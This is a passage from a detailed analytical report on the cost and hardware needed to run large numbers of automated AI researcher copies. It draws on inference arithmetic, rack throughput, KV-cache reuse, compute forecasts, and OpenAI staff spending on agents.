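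If a model with 300 billion active parameters could do a researcher's work, the project's cluster could run about 275 million copies even at 10 percent utilization, at less than $1,000 a year each. Nobody knows how large an automated researcher has to be. The Chinchilla ratio doesn't determine this, because it gives the best model size for a training budget and doesn't include the cost of running the model afterward.

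A program that planned to run its model heavily would have good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens. For a fixed training budget, the number of copies the cluster can run grows with the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the model would have about 4 trillion parameters, and the cluster could run ten times as many copies, or 81 million at 40 percent utilization. The smaller model would probably be somewhat less capable, and it would need more than 8,000 trillion training tokens.

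Training on long tasks has a similar effect. Finnveden considers the possibility that a model can learn only one lesson from a whole task, such as an hour of work, instead of one from every token. Training then takes far more compute, but running the finished model takes no more than before, so the cluster that trained it can run many more copies. Reinforcement learning on long research tasks could raise the count in this way.

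Many current models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. In the most common design, a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. The formula still works if N counts only the active parameters, because training and writing both use only those, and N cancels as before. But the number of training tokens changes. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds that as the number of experts grows, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises at every budget studied. The cluster used to train a sparse model that way could therefore run more copies of it.

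The same paper cites a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters that matched a dense model with 6.1 billion. If that advantage held for the worked example, the cluster could run about seven times as many copies of an equally capable model, or 58 million at 40 percent utilization. That is a large extrapolation, because the example's model is more than 6,000 times as large as the dense model in the comparison. The chips would also have to hold the inactive parameters in memory.

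GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that if a model's performance depends on thinking longer, and so using more computing power for each task, a developer can run fewer copies at once and the first human-level systems will cost more. A later comment on Finnveden's post advises readers to discount the post's exact estimates, which assume the model designs and scaling laws of the time.

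In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt imagined an AI that matches top human experts but costs $3,000 an hour, ten times the $300 he assumed for a person. A company spending $15 million an hour on computing could afford to run 5,000 of these AIs at once. Greenblatt counted them as 20,000 human equivalents because they would work around the clock. Each human equivalent would cost about $6.6 million a year, roughly 4,000 times what Aschenbrenner's assumptions imply.

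Greenblatt expected this shortage to be brief. If efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, the 20,000 would become a million. A program might still have to pay the early price for several months of its first budget year, and it would be risky to assume that the improvement will arrive on schedule.

### Whether the program would give up its cluster

The arithmetic gives the number of researchers a cluster could run, but the program may want the chips for something else. In *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay in Inference Magazine, Wiseman and McClements (2025) ask where a better model would be trained if the copies are meant to build one. They guess that a typical AI company uses about 60 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 20 percent for its largest training run, 10 percent for experiments and 10 percent for other work. Chips for automated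 researchers would have to come out of the share for experiments, which they consider the main limit on research.

They conclude that a lab should run no copies until the AI's ideas are better than those of its best human researchers. Copies whose ideas were only as good would use up chips without improving the choice of experiments. They allow that this conclusion would change if the copies needed very few chips to run, or became much better than people at predicting which experiments will work.

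The percentages don't transfer well to a national program, which might have no customers to serve. But if the program did give its researchers only a tenth of the cluster in the worked example, it could run about 810,000 copies at 40 percent utilization or 200,000 at 10 percent, for $24 billion a year. Each copy would cost the same as before, because the number of copies and their share of the cluster's cost shrink by the same factor. The objection is a good reason to doubt a count of 8 million copies, but it doesn't change the estimate of $30,000 to $120,000 a year for each copy.

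The best reply is that the program can divide its cluster. Aschenbrenner already sets aside half the chips for experiments in his estimate, and he expects the automated researchers to need only a handful of large training runs a year. A research note from the think tank Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), models a case close to the worked example, in which a developer trains an AGI with 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, then uses half of that computing power to improve its algorithms and the other half to keep retraining the model.

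In the model, retraining delays progress without stopping it. With the main settings, software improvement runs away after about 16 months, compared with five months if the developer never had to retrain. Starting with a 30-day training run shortens the 16 months to ten. The note is rough by its own description, and the model assumes that algorithms are already improving about ten times faster than they were in 2025. It also doesn't distinguish the chips that run researchers from those that run their experiments. The note therefore shows where the next model would be trained, but not whether experiments would slow the researchers.

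The rule of running no copies until their ideas beat the best human ones is too strict, because researchers do more than think of ideas. Aschenbrenner reports that colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding bugs and careless experiments could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. If a program gave half its cluster to copies and they made experiments on the other half three times as productive, it would get 1.5 times as much from the cluster as before. OpenAI's heavy use of agents is also evidence against the rule, since people there still decide which ideas to pursue.

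A program that divided the example's cluster in half would have between 1 million and 4 million copies and would spend $122 billion a year on inference.

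## Working out the chips needed to serve a million researchers

The cost per copy in the worked example depends heavily on a guess about utilization. An estimator can avoid this guess by calculating how long a real rack of chips takes to serve a known model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does this for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI was studying whether the world's chips could keep up with demand for tokens, but the same arithmetic gives the number of racks that a million copies would need.

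The rack is Nvidia's NVL72, which connects 72 chips so closely that they can run one large model together. Nvidia had sold two versions by the end of 2025:

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 4-bit precision, in FLOP per second | 7.2 × 10^17 | 1.08 × 10^18 |
| Fast memory | 13.4 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 576 terabytes | 576 terabytes |
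| Racks sold | 27,000 | 21,000 |

These 48,000 racks made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At four bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 500 gigabytes.

### Reading the input and writing the output

A model serves a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the input, which for an agent might be its instructions, some code and the result of its last test. It processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores numbers for each one, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them when processing later tokens. During decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, reading from the cache for each.

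Arithmetic limits prefill, because the rack fetches the parameters from memory once and then uses them on thousands of tokens. Epoch AI counts two kinds of operation for each token:

> operations on parameters = 2 × active parameters
>
> operations on attention = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

The first is the 2N of the earlier formula. In the second, layers are the model's successive stages, and heads are the parts of each layer that compare tokens. A longer input has more tokens, and each is compared with more others, so the computation attention needs to read an input grows with the square of its length. For an input of 8,000 tokens, a GB200 rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request.

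Memory bandwidth limits decode. The rack has to read all 500 gigabytes of parameters again for each token it writes, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and then does only one token's worth of arithmetic with them. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore takes at least 868 milliseconds. The rack must also read each request's KV cache for every token, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request over the 1,000 tokens.

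That second requirement is small because Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token. The compression triples or quadruples the computation attention needs during decode, but the processors have spare capacity at that stage.

### What determines a rack's output

The number of requests a rack handles at once is its batch size. With one request, the rack would write about 1,150 tokens per second and leave its processors almost idle. A second request would nearly double the output, because one reading of the parameters serves both. (A mixture of experts does somewhat better than this at very small batch sizes, since it can skip the experts it doesn't need.)

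The idle processors can also do useful work during decode. In a technique called chunked prefill, the rack reads the next requests' input while it writes output for the current ones. The time for a batch is then the total arithmetic or the total data movement, whichever takes longer. For B requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI gets:

> arithmetic = 1.5 × B milliseconds
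>
> data movement = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 869 requests. Up to that point, every added request raises the rack's output, which peaks at 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 per second. (Epoch AI puts the arithmetic for decode at 0.3 milliseconds in one place and 0.5 in another. The lower value would raise the peak by about 15 percent.) Beyond 869 requests, more copies share the same total output. With 869 copies, each would get about 770 tokens per second, and with 19,000, each would get 35. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack reaches its peak at 130 requests.

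Speculative decoding eases the bandwidth limit, but it doesn't help once arithmetic is the limit. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full reading of the parameters and the cache. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't help with prefill.

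With these techniques, a GB200 rack could in theory generate 610,000 tokens per second. Real racks are slower because chips have to wait for one another and software adds delays. To correct for this, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The runs came from InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says that every result links to a public record of the run, so anyone can check it.

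In the best fit, the chips reach 65 percent of their peak arithmetic and 30 percent of their peak bandwidth, and lose 5 milliseconds at each decode step. This lowers the rack's estimated output by about a third, to 400,000 tokens per second. The uncorrected model had overestimated the output of the test runs fivefold on average, but Epoch AI says the rack needs a smaller correction because the error shrinks at high output. However, even the highest-output runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the 400,000 figure is an extrapolation.

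### Racks for a million copies

Epoch AI applied the corrected model to all 48,000 racks at three context lengths, with 1,000 tokens of output per request. Dividing its totals by the number of racks, and then by 35 tokens per second for each copy, gives the hardware for a million copies:

| Input per request | Output of 48,000 racks, tokens per second | Output of one rack | Copies per rack | Racks for a million copies | Chips |
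|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 417,000 | 11,900 | 84 | 6,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 125,000 | 3,570 | 280 | 20,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 10,400 | 298 | 3,360 | 242,000 |

The longest input is 16 times the length of the shortest but needs 40 times as many racks, mainly because of the extra attention computation in prefill.

An automated researcher probably belongs near the bottom of the table, where contexts are longest. Epoch AI chose 8,000 tokens to represent general use and 25,000 as the average for coding agents, and added 128,000 because long coding sessions can go well beyond that average. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) later recorded how SemiAnalysis staff used coding agents and found a median input of 142,000 tokens and a median output of 444. Planners who budgeted for 8,000 tokens of context would buy far too few racks.

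Even 3,360 racks is 7 percent of the 48,000. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, those racks provide about 600,000 H100-equivalents, and Berg and Ho's cluster of 27 million could run about 45 million copies. The worked example gave 2 million to 8 million copies on the same cluster, mainly because its model uses more than 1,000 times as many parameters per token.

Utilization also falls sharply as contexts get longer. If we count only 2N FLOP for each token written, as the earlier formula does, and compare that with the racks' peak speed at 16-bit precision, utilization is about 15 percent with 8,000 tokens of input, 4 percent with 25,000 and 0.4 percent with 128,000. The chips spend the rest of the time on reading and attention. Utilization would fall less for a much larger model, because attention makes up a smaller share of its arithmetic. For a model like Kimi K2.6, though, the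 5 to 30 percent that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI in 2025 would greatly overstate how much a long-context agent can write.

The speed of 35 tokens per second is roughly the slowest that people find acceptable. Epoch AI's spot checks of four commercial models found speeds between 30 and 60. Nobody has to watch an automated researcher work, so a program could run its copies more slowly and fit more of them on each rack.

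The table also assumes that every copy writes nonstop. In the AgentX recordings, the median pause between an agent's requests, mostly spent waiting for a tool, was 3.84 seconds. Writing 444 tokens at 35 per second takes about 13 seconds. Based on these medians, each copy would write about 77% of the time, which would reduce the 3,360 racks to about 2,600.

A more serious problem is that Kimi K2.6 probably isn't good enough for the job. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, it scored about the same as GPT-5 and 8 points below GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model from April 2026. Newer models have passed GPT-5.5 but may not be good enough either. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization tried Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's work in November 2026, and neither met its standard for an employee.

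Prices give a rough idea of how much more hardware a better model would need. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, charges close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then be about 3.75 times as expensive to serve, and a million copies of it, each with 128,000 tokens of context, would need about 12,600 racks.

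### Keeping the context in memory

Epoch AI's model treats every request as new, so the rack reads 128,000 tokens, writes 1,000 and discards the KV cache. But after each tool call, an agent sends back the whole conversation with a little added at the end, and a server that has kept the cache needs to read only the new part. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) describes agents as "mostly rereading what they've already seen".

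The AgentX benchmark measures the effect by replaying 393 recorded coding sessions with their original pauses. One test ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, the generation used in the GB300 rack. With 384 sessions running at once, 91 percent of the context was already in the server's fast memory and another 1.4 percent was in ordinary memory, so the server had to process less than a tenth of the input again.

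At that density, a million sessions would need about 2,600 such servers, which together hold as many chips as 290 racks. That is less than a tenth of the 3,360 racks for Kimi K2.6, even though DeepSeek's model is larger. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session in this test doesn't have to reach 35 tokens per second.

Epoch AI's own numbers can show how much of the saving would remain at that speed. If every copy's context stayed in memory, prefill would almost disappear and the rack would only have to write:

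1. A context of 128,000 tokens at 35 kilobytes each takes up about 4.5 gigabytes.
2. At 35 tokens per second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds for each step. It loses 5 of them to fixed delays and spends 2.9 reading the parameters at 30 percent of peak bandwidth, which leaves 20.7.
3. In 20.7 milliseconds it can read about 3.6 terabytes of cache, enough for 800 copies.

A million copies would then need about 1,250 racks instead of 3,360. Speculative decoding would reduce the number further, until each GB200 rack ran out of memory at about 2,900 copies. At that limit, a million copies would need about 350 racks, which is close to the 290 from the AgentX test.

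Memory can therefore matter more than arithmetic speed when a program chooses its chips. Quilici and colleagues also tested a server with eight older B200 chips, which have about two thirds as much memory as the B300. The parameters take up the same space on both, so the B200 server held only about half as much context (22 million tokens versus 43 million). With 196 sessions, it could read just 73 percent of the context from fast memory.

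The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic, so it misses this difference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). A program that specified its cluster only in H100-equivalents could end up with chips that train well but hold too few agents.

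Automated researchers also wait longer than coding agents, because an experiment can take hours. Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes by default, but a server could move the cache to ordinary memory while the experiment runs. In a test of AMD's software, restoring a 32,000-token context took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds.

Losing the cache occasionally adds little compute, though. On Epoch AI's figures, rereading 128,000 tokens takes up a whole rack for about a tenth of a second. If each of a million copies lost its cache once an hour, the rereading would keep about 27 racks busy. Rereading takes a lot of compute only when it happens at every step, as a single-turn model assumes.

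About 44 percent of the recorded sessions started at least one subagent, a separate stream of work with its own context that reports back to the main agent. AgentX counts the main agent and all its subagents as one session, but the cost identity counts each stream that writes tokens as a copy. A program with a million researchers may therefore need to pay for several million copies.

### Fewer copies at higher speed

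Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, works out how a lab might choose between running more copies of a model and running faster ones. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research during that year. Dean imagines that the company designs a large inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth, making each chip roughly comparable to one of today's NVL72 racks for decode. The chip would run a 10-trillion-parameter model, which takes up 5 terabytes at 4-bit precision.

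To run as many copies as possible, the company puts one instance of the model on each chip and fills the remaining memory with KV caches. Dean sets aside 11 terabytes for the caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. At that rate, 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies. The chip reads 16 terabytes for every step, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

For the highest speed, the company spreads each instance over ten chips and gives it only ten copies. Each instance then has much less cache to read and ten times the bandwidth, so each copy writes 1,350 tokens per second, 30 times as fast as before. But the same 1,000 chips now run just 1,000 copies. Their total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, so each token costs about 15 times as much.

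Dean gives the model 250 layers and stores 50,000 numbers per layer for each token. At one byte per number, a 20,000-token context would take up 250 gigabytes, and only 44 copies would fit. Dean's figure of 440 copies requires a cache a tenth of that size, and Dean doesn't say where the saving comes from. The smaller cache is still a reasonable assumption, because Kimi K2.6 stores only about a thirty-sixth as much per token as each of Dean's 440 copies would. The context length is less realistic, since the AgentX median is seven times as long.

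Dean expects the company to settle somewhere between the two extremes and gives its choices for each quarter of 2027. The last column divides the company's spending on research automation by the number of copies:

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Parameters | Yearly cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | $16,000 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | $15,000 |
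| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | $14,400 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | $18,000 |

The first-quarter speed matches the bandwidth calculation if each instance runs on four chips and serves 300 copies. Each instance would then read 12.5 terabytes per step at 2,880 terabytes per second, which gives 230 steps per second.

Dean doesn't state a cost per copy, but the forecast's figures imply one. In the fourth quarter, the company spends $45 billion on computing and uses 6 percent of its computing power to run automated researchers. That share comes to $2.7 billion a quarter, or $10.8 billion a year, which is $18,000 a year for each of the 600,000 copies. A copy that wrote nonstop would produce about 13.6 billion tokens a year, at a cost of $1.33 per million.

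The forecast's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. That is roughly 670 tokens per second, so total output would be 2.6 times what the table implies, from the same 6 percent of the company's computing power. A million copies would cost $10,800 each. The table is the safer source because Dean gives the chips and model sizes behind it.

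Pricing the researchers by the chips they use gives a much lower cost. Dean prices the special inference chip at $600,000 and expects the company to use the equivalent of 10,000 of them for automated research in the fourth quarter. That comes to $6 billion, which spread over four years is $1.5 billion a year, or $2,500 per copy. The $18,000 figure is higher because it is based on the company's average rate for all its computing. A program that budgeted $2,500 per copy would be relying on a chip that was only a forecast when Dean described it.

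All these costs also depend on the scenario's assumptions about software. The model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during the year while becoming far more capable, because automated researchers keep finding better algorithms. If it stayed at 10 trillion, the fourth quarter's 600,000 copies would run at about 260 tokens per second instead of 430, at the same cost.

Speed is also worth less when agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. At 430 tokens per second, an agent writes AgentX's median of 444 tokens in about one second and then waits 3.84 seconds for the tool. Its duty cycle, the share of time it spends writing, is about 0.21, compared with 0.77 at 35 tokens per second. It writes 12 times as fast as the slower agent but completes only about 3.4 times as many steps in the same time. Its cache also takes up memory while it waits. Paying for speed makes most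 sense when a researcher has to think at length before acting.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

Epoch AI made a more recent estimate by starting from the supply of memory. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarizes a version in which Li projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, from 2025 through 2027. The supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li converted the shipments into a number of GB300 chips and multiplied by the number of agents, meaning continuously running sessions, that each chip could run at once.

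Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a result of 30 million to 170 million agents using frontier models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. Claude Fable 5 alone accounts for a range of 30 million to 60 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents. These totals cover all the chips made in three years, most of which will be used for other work. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centers could also keep some of them from being used.

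One Fable 5 agent takes up as much hardware as 32 to 63 DeepSeek agents, and the AgentX server ran 48 DeepSeek sessions on each chip. If Li assumed a similar number per chip in the estimate, a chip could run 0.8 to 1.5 Fable 5 agents. A million Fable 5 agents would then need 660,000 to 1.3 million chips, or about 9,000 to 18,000 racks. The 12,600 racks derived from GPT-5.5's price fall within that range, although that derivation leaves out any reuse of context.

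The 32- to 63-fold gap between the two models is a reason for caution, because total size alone can't explain it. Quilici and colleagues put Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, less than twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows little about the design of closed models, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the gap is real.

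The next table puts the estimates in the same units. It counts 2.5 H100-equivalents for each current Nvidia chip, and prices each H100-equivalent at the $34,000 from Berg and Ho's third year, spread over four years:

| Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents for a million copies | Yearly cost per copy, before electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens of input | 15,000 | $130 |
| Kimi K2.6, 25,000 tokens | 50,000 | $430 |
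| DeepSeek V4 Pro at AgentX's density, no minimum speed | 52,000 | $440 |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens kept in memory, no speculative decoding | 225,000 | $1,900 |
| Kimi K2.6, 128,000 tokens read again for each request | 600,000 | $5,100 |
| Dean's fourth quarter of 2027, at 430 tokens per second | 1.7 million | $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5, from Epoch AI's agent estimate | 1.6 million to 3.3 million | $14,000 to $28,000 |

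Dean expects an H100-equivalent to cost $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027, including operating costs. Those estimates would cut every figure in the last column by at least 40 percent.

The Fable 5 range is the most relevant for a program that wants researchers at least as capable as today's frontier models, though it is also among the least certain. In that range, a million copies would use 6 to 12 percent of Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents, so half of the cluster could run about 4 million to 8 million copies, compared with 1 million to 4 million in the worked example.

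## Pricing a researcher from what agents use today

The estimates so far start from chips. OpenAI has published how much inference its staff use and how long their agents run, which makes it possible to start from usage instead.

### What OpenAI's staff use

In mid-August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of inference a day. At the 90th percentile, the level that only one person in ten exceeds, the figure was more than $7,000. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to The Rundown AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives $23,000 a day for OpenAI's top researchers, presumably the 90th percentile again. All four figures value the tokens at list price, and the table below multiplies them by 250 workdays:

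| | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | $150,000 |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | $1.75 million |
| Median, October | $2,400 | $600,000 |
| 90th percentile, October | $23,000 | $5.75 million |

If OpenAI's average includes weekends, the yearly figures should be 46 percent higher. They are also based on the rate at one moment, and usage has been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

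OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A program that employed only scientists might therefore see a different median. The company also says its counts cover most but not all agent use, so the true spending is probably somewhat higher.

Greenblatt assumes a human expert costs $300 an hour, or $600,000 for a 2,000-hour year, which equals the October median. So at list price, a typical member of the organization was using inference that cost about as much as one such expert. But that is the cost of equipping a person with agents, and a national program needs the cost of the agents themselves.

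### From spending per person to cost per agent

Dividing October's $2,400 by that month's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher gives $421, which isn't a valid cost per agent-workday because the $2,400 is a median and the 5.7 is an average over the whole organization. If nine people use $100 of inference each and a tenth uses $9,100, the median is $100 and the average is $1,000. The tenth person's agents make up most of the running time but have no effect on the median.

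The calculation needs average spending, which has to be at least a certain amount. Half the staff use at least the median, and a tenth use at least the 90th percentile. Average spending is lowest if everyone in the bottom half uses nothing, the next 40 percent use exactly the median, and the top tenth use exactly the 90th percentile:

> lowest average = 0.4 × $2,400 + 0.1 × $23,000 = $3,260 a day

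That gives $572 per agent-workday, so the $421 is too low even in the most favorable case.

There is no matching upper limit, because the heaviest users could be spending any amount. One high estimate is $19,600 a day, which assumes that everyone in the bottom half spends the median, the next 40 percent spend the 90th percentile, and the top tenth average four times the 90th percentile.

For a middle estimate, we can fit a lognormal curve, which statisticians often use for incomes and other quantities where a few people have far more than the rest. The spread of the curve, σ, comes from the two published figures:

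> σ = ln(90th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.28
>
> average = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2)

For October σ is about 1.76, and the average comes to 4.7 times the median, or $11,400 a day. The same steps work for August, when the organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. An agent that never stops runs for 1,095 agent-workdays a year, which gives the last three rows of the table:

| | August | October |
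|---|---|---|
| Average spending per person per day: low | $940 | $3,260 |
| Middle | $3,800 | $11,400 |
| High | $5,900 | $19,600 |
| Cost per agent-workday: low | $300 | $570 |
| Middle | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| High | $1,900 | $3,400 |
| One agent running all year: low | $330,000 | $630,000 |
| Middle | $1.3 million | $2.2 million |
| High | $2.1 million | $3.8 million |

OpenAI's running time probably includes the time agents spend waiting for tools, and if so, these costs already reflect the duty cycle. Subagents are a bigger problem. OpenAI includes them when it counts how many agents a person runs at once, but it doesn't say in its September account whether their hours count toward running time. If their tokens count toward spending but their hours don't count toward running time, the table overstates the cost of a single stream of work.

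An agent-workday also became 1.6 to 1.9 times as expensive between August and October, depending on the row. People were running more agents, and each hour an agent ran used more tokens or more expensive ones, perhaps because staff had switched to a newer model or were giving agents longer contexts.

### Apple, Meta and the price of a token

Apple's reported token allowance provides a rough check. Epoch AI cites reports that the company allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, or $75,000 over a year of 250 working days. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens, or one million for every $60. It would buy 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6.

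Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both input and output tokens. Epoch AI converts this to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At the Opus 4.7 rate, those output tokens would cost about $60 per employee per day, or roughly $20,000 a year.

OpenAI's August median was therefore twice Apple's limit and ten times Meta's average. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI published the Apple and Meta figures in May, when agents did less, and because many Meta employees aren't engineers. Apple's figure is more useful to a government than OpenAI's because it is the most that a large, rich company decided to let an engineer spend. OpenAI's researchers use their own employer's models, and nobody has agreed to pay the list price for that use.

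The Apple conversion also allows the cost of an agent-workday to be calculated from token prices. Epoch AI assumes that a coding agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, and that 80 percent of the tokens it reads are billed at the discounted price for cached input. Prices of $25 per million tokens written, $5 per million read and 50 cents per million read from the cache reproduce Epoch AI's $60 figure.

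The sessions recorded for AgentX involve much more reading, and their medians of 142,000 tokens read and 444 written per request give another estimate:

1. At 35 tokens per second, each request takes about 16.5 seconds, including the 3.84-second pause, so an agent makes about 1,740 requests in eight hours.
2. If 92 percent of the input is in the cache, as in the AgentX test, a request costs 6.5 cents for cached input, 5.7 cents for new input and 1.1 cents for output, or about 13 cents altogether.
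3. At that price, 1,740 requests cost about $230.

Combining medians like this is crude, but $230 is well below even the low estimate of $570 for October. Faster writing could explain some of the difference. An agent that wrote instantly and spent all its time waiting for tools would make 7,500 requests in eight hours and cost $1,000. To reach the middle estimate of $2,000, OpenAI's staff would also need a more expensive model than Opus 4.7, longer contexts, or subagents whose hours aren't counted. All three are plausible, but this comparison is some reason to favor the lower half of the range for a single agent.

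More than nine tenths of the $230 pays for reading. The written tokens alone would come to only about $19.

### What the tokens cost to serve

The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's figures don't include what the company pays to run its agents. If Epoch AI's guess of a 50 percent gross margin (the share of the price left after the direct costs of serving) is right, an agent running all year at October's rate would cost OpenAI between $310,000 and $1.9 million, with a middle estimate of $1.1 million.

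The cost may have fallen since Epoch AI made that guess in May. At the start of July, Hess (2026) reported that OpenAI engineers claimed to have found a way to cut inference costs in half. If the method works for every model and OpenAI has not changed its prices, the margin would rise to 75 percent and the middle estimate would fall to about $550,000. But OpenAI's staff may now be using newer models with different margins, so a 50 percent margin is still the more sensible starting point.

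Margins also depend on which expenses count as serving costs. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's finances, Epoch AI assumed that 40 percent of the company's stock compensation went toward running models rather than research and development. It chose that figure to match the share of computing that goes to inference, and called it a best guess. A government that served its own model would also need engineers to keep it running, and their pay belongs in the cost per token.

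Halving the list price still leaves these figures far above the ones based on hardware. Epoch AI's agent estimate implied chip costs of $14,000 to $28,000 a year for each copy of Claude Fable 5. The $230 workday comes to about $250,000 a year at list price, or $127,000 after removing a 50 percent margin, which is 4.5 to 9 times the chip cost. The middle estimate from OpenAI's spending is about 40 to 80 times the chip cost.

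Part of the difference is that the hardware figures leave out electricity and staff and assume that agents keep every chip fully occupied, while a commercial service has to keep spare capacity for busy hours. Labs may also earn an unusually high margin on cached input, which needs little computation once the cache is in memory. If so, applying a single 50 percent margin overstates the cost of agents, because so much of what they use is cached input. OpenAI could settle this by publishing what its agents' tokens cost to serve, or just how many chips they occupy.

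For now, a program that buys from a lab should budget from list prices and negotiate down. A program that owns its cluster has more reason to use the hardware figures, but it should add an allowance for idle chips and test that allowance on a small fleet first.

The median of 101 respondents to an OpenAI survey would hypothetically trade 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Suppose a team of ten gives up four people for those three months, each costing $600,000 a year. The access would then be worth $400,000 a year to each of the six who remain. That is less than the $600,000 of inference that the median person was using at list price in October, but more than the $300,000 that inference would cost to serve at a 50 percent margin.

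On those numbers, the agents are worth their cost to OpenAI but might not be to a customer paying full price. Mean usage is higher than median usage, so agents would be a worse deal for a whole organization than for the median user. The respondents also weren't making a real decision, and people who wanted to keep using agents had little reason to understate their value.

### Paying for work that agents don't finish

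An agent costs the same to run whether or not it finishes its task. In October, OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This rate varied by kind of work, and was 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for those that involved writing code to serve models.

One way to use these rates is to ask how much finished work a year of running time buys. An agent that never stops works 4.4 times as many hours as a person. If it takes as long over each task as a person would and fails 54 percent of the time, it completes about two human years of work. At the middle serving cost of $1.1 million, each of those years costs about $540,000:

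| Kind of task | Completed without help | Human years of work per agent-year | Serving cost per human year of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.5 | $315,000 |
| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% | 2.0 | $540,000 |
| All tasks of four to eight hours | 35% | 1.5 | $710,000 |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | 1.1 | $1 million |

At list price, the costs in the last column would double. Every cost in the column would fall by two thirds if an agent finished in a third of the assumed time. OpenAI's running-time figures don't include the time an agent takes per task, so outsiders can't correct the speed assumption.

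A program also can't assume that retrying will eventually complete every task. If each attempt had an independent 46 percent chance of success, an agent would need an average of 2.2 attempts per task. If agents could instead always do 46 percent of the tasks and never do the rest, every retry would be wasted. The gap between 79 percent and 25 percent suggests that success depends heavily on the task, which makes retries less useful than the 2.2 average implies.

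At OpenAI a person can take over when an agent fails. The cost of handing over a task is then:

> cost of attempt + cost of review + (1 − success rate) × cost of a person doing the task

A three-hour task costs $900 by hand if the researcher costs $300 an hour. Three hours of an agent's time costs about $375 at the middle serving estimate, and half an hour of human review costs $150. At a 46 percent success rate, delegating the task costs about $1,010, slightly more than doing it by hand. The cost falls to $710 at a 79 percent success rate and rises to $1,200 at 25 percent. Delegation breaks even at a success rate of 58 percent.

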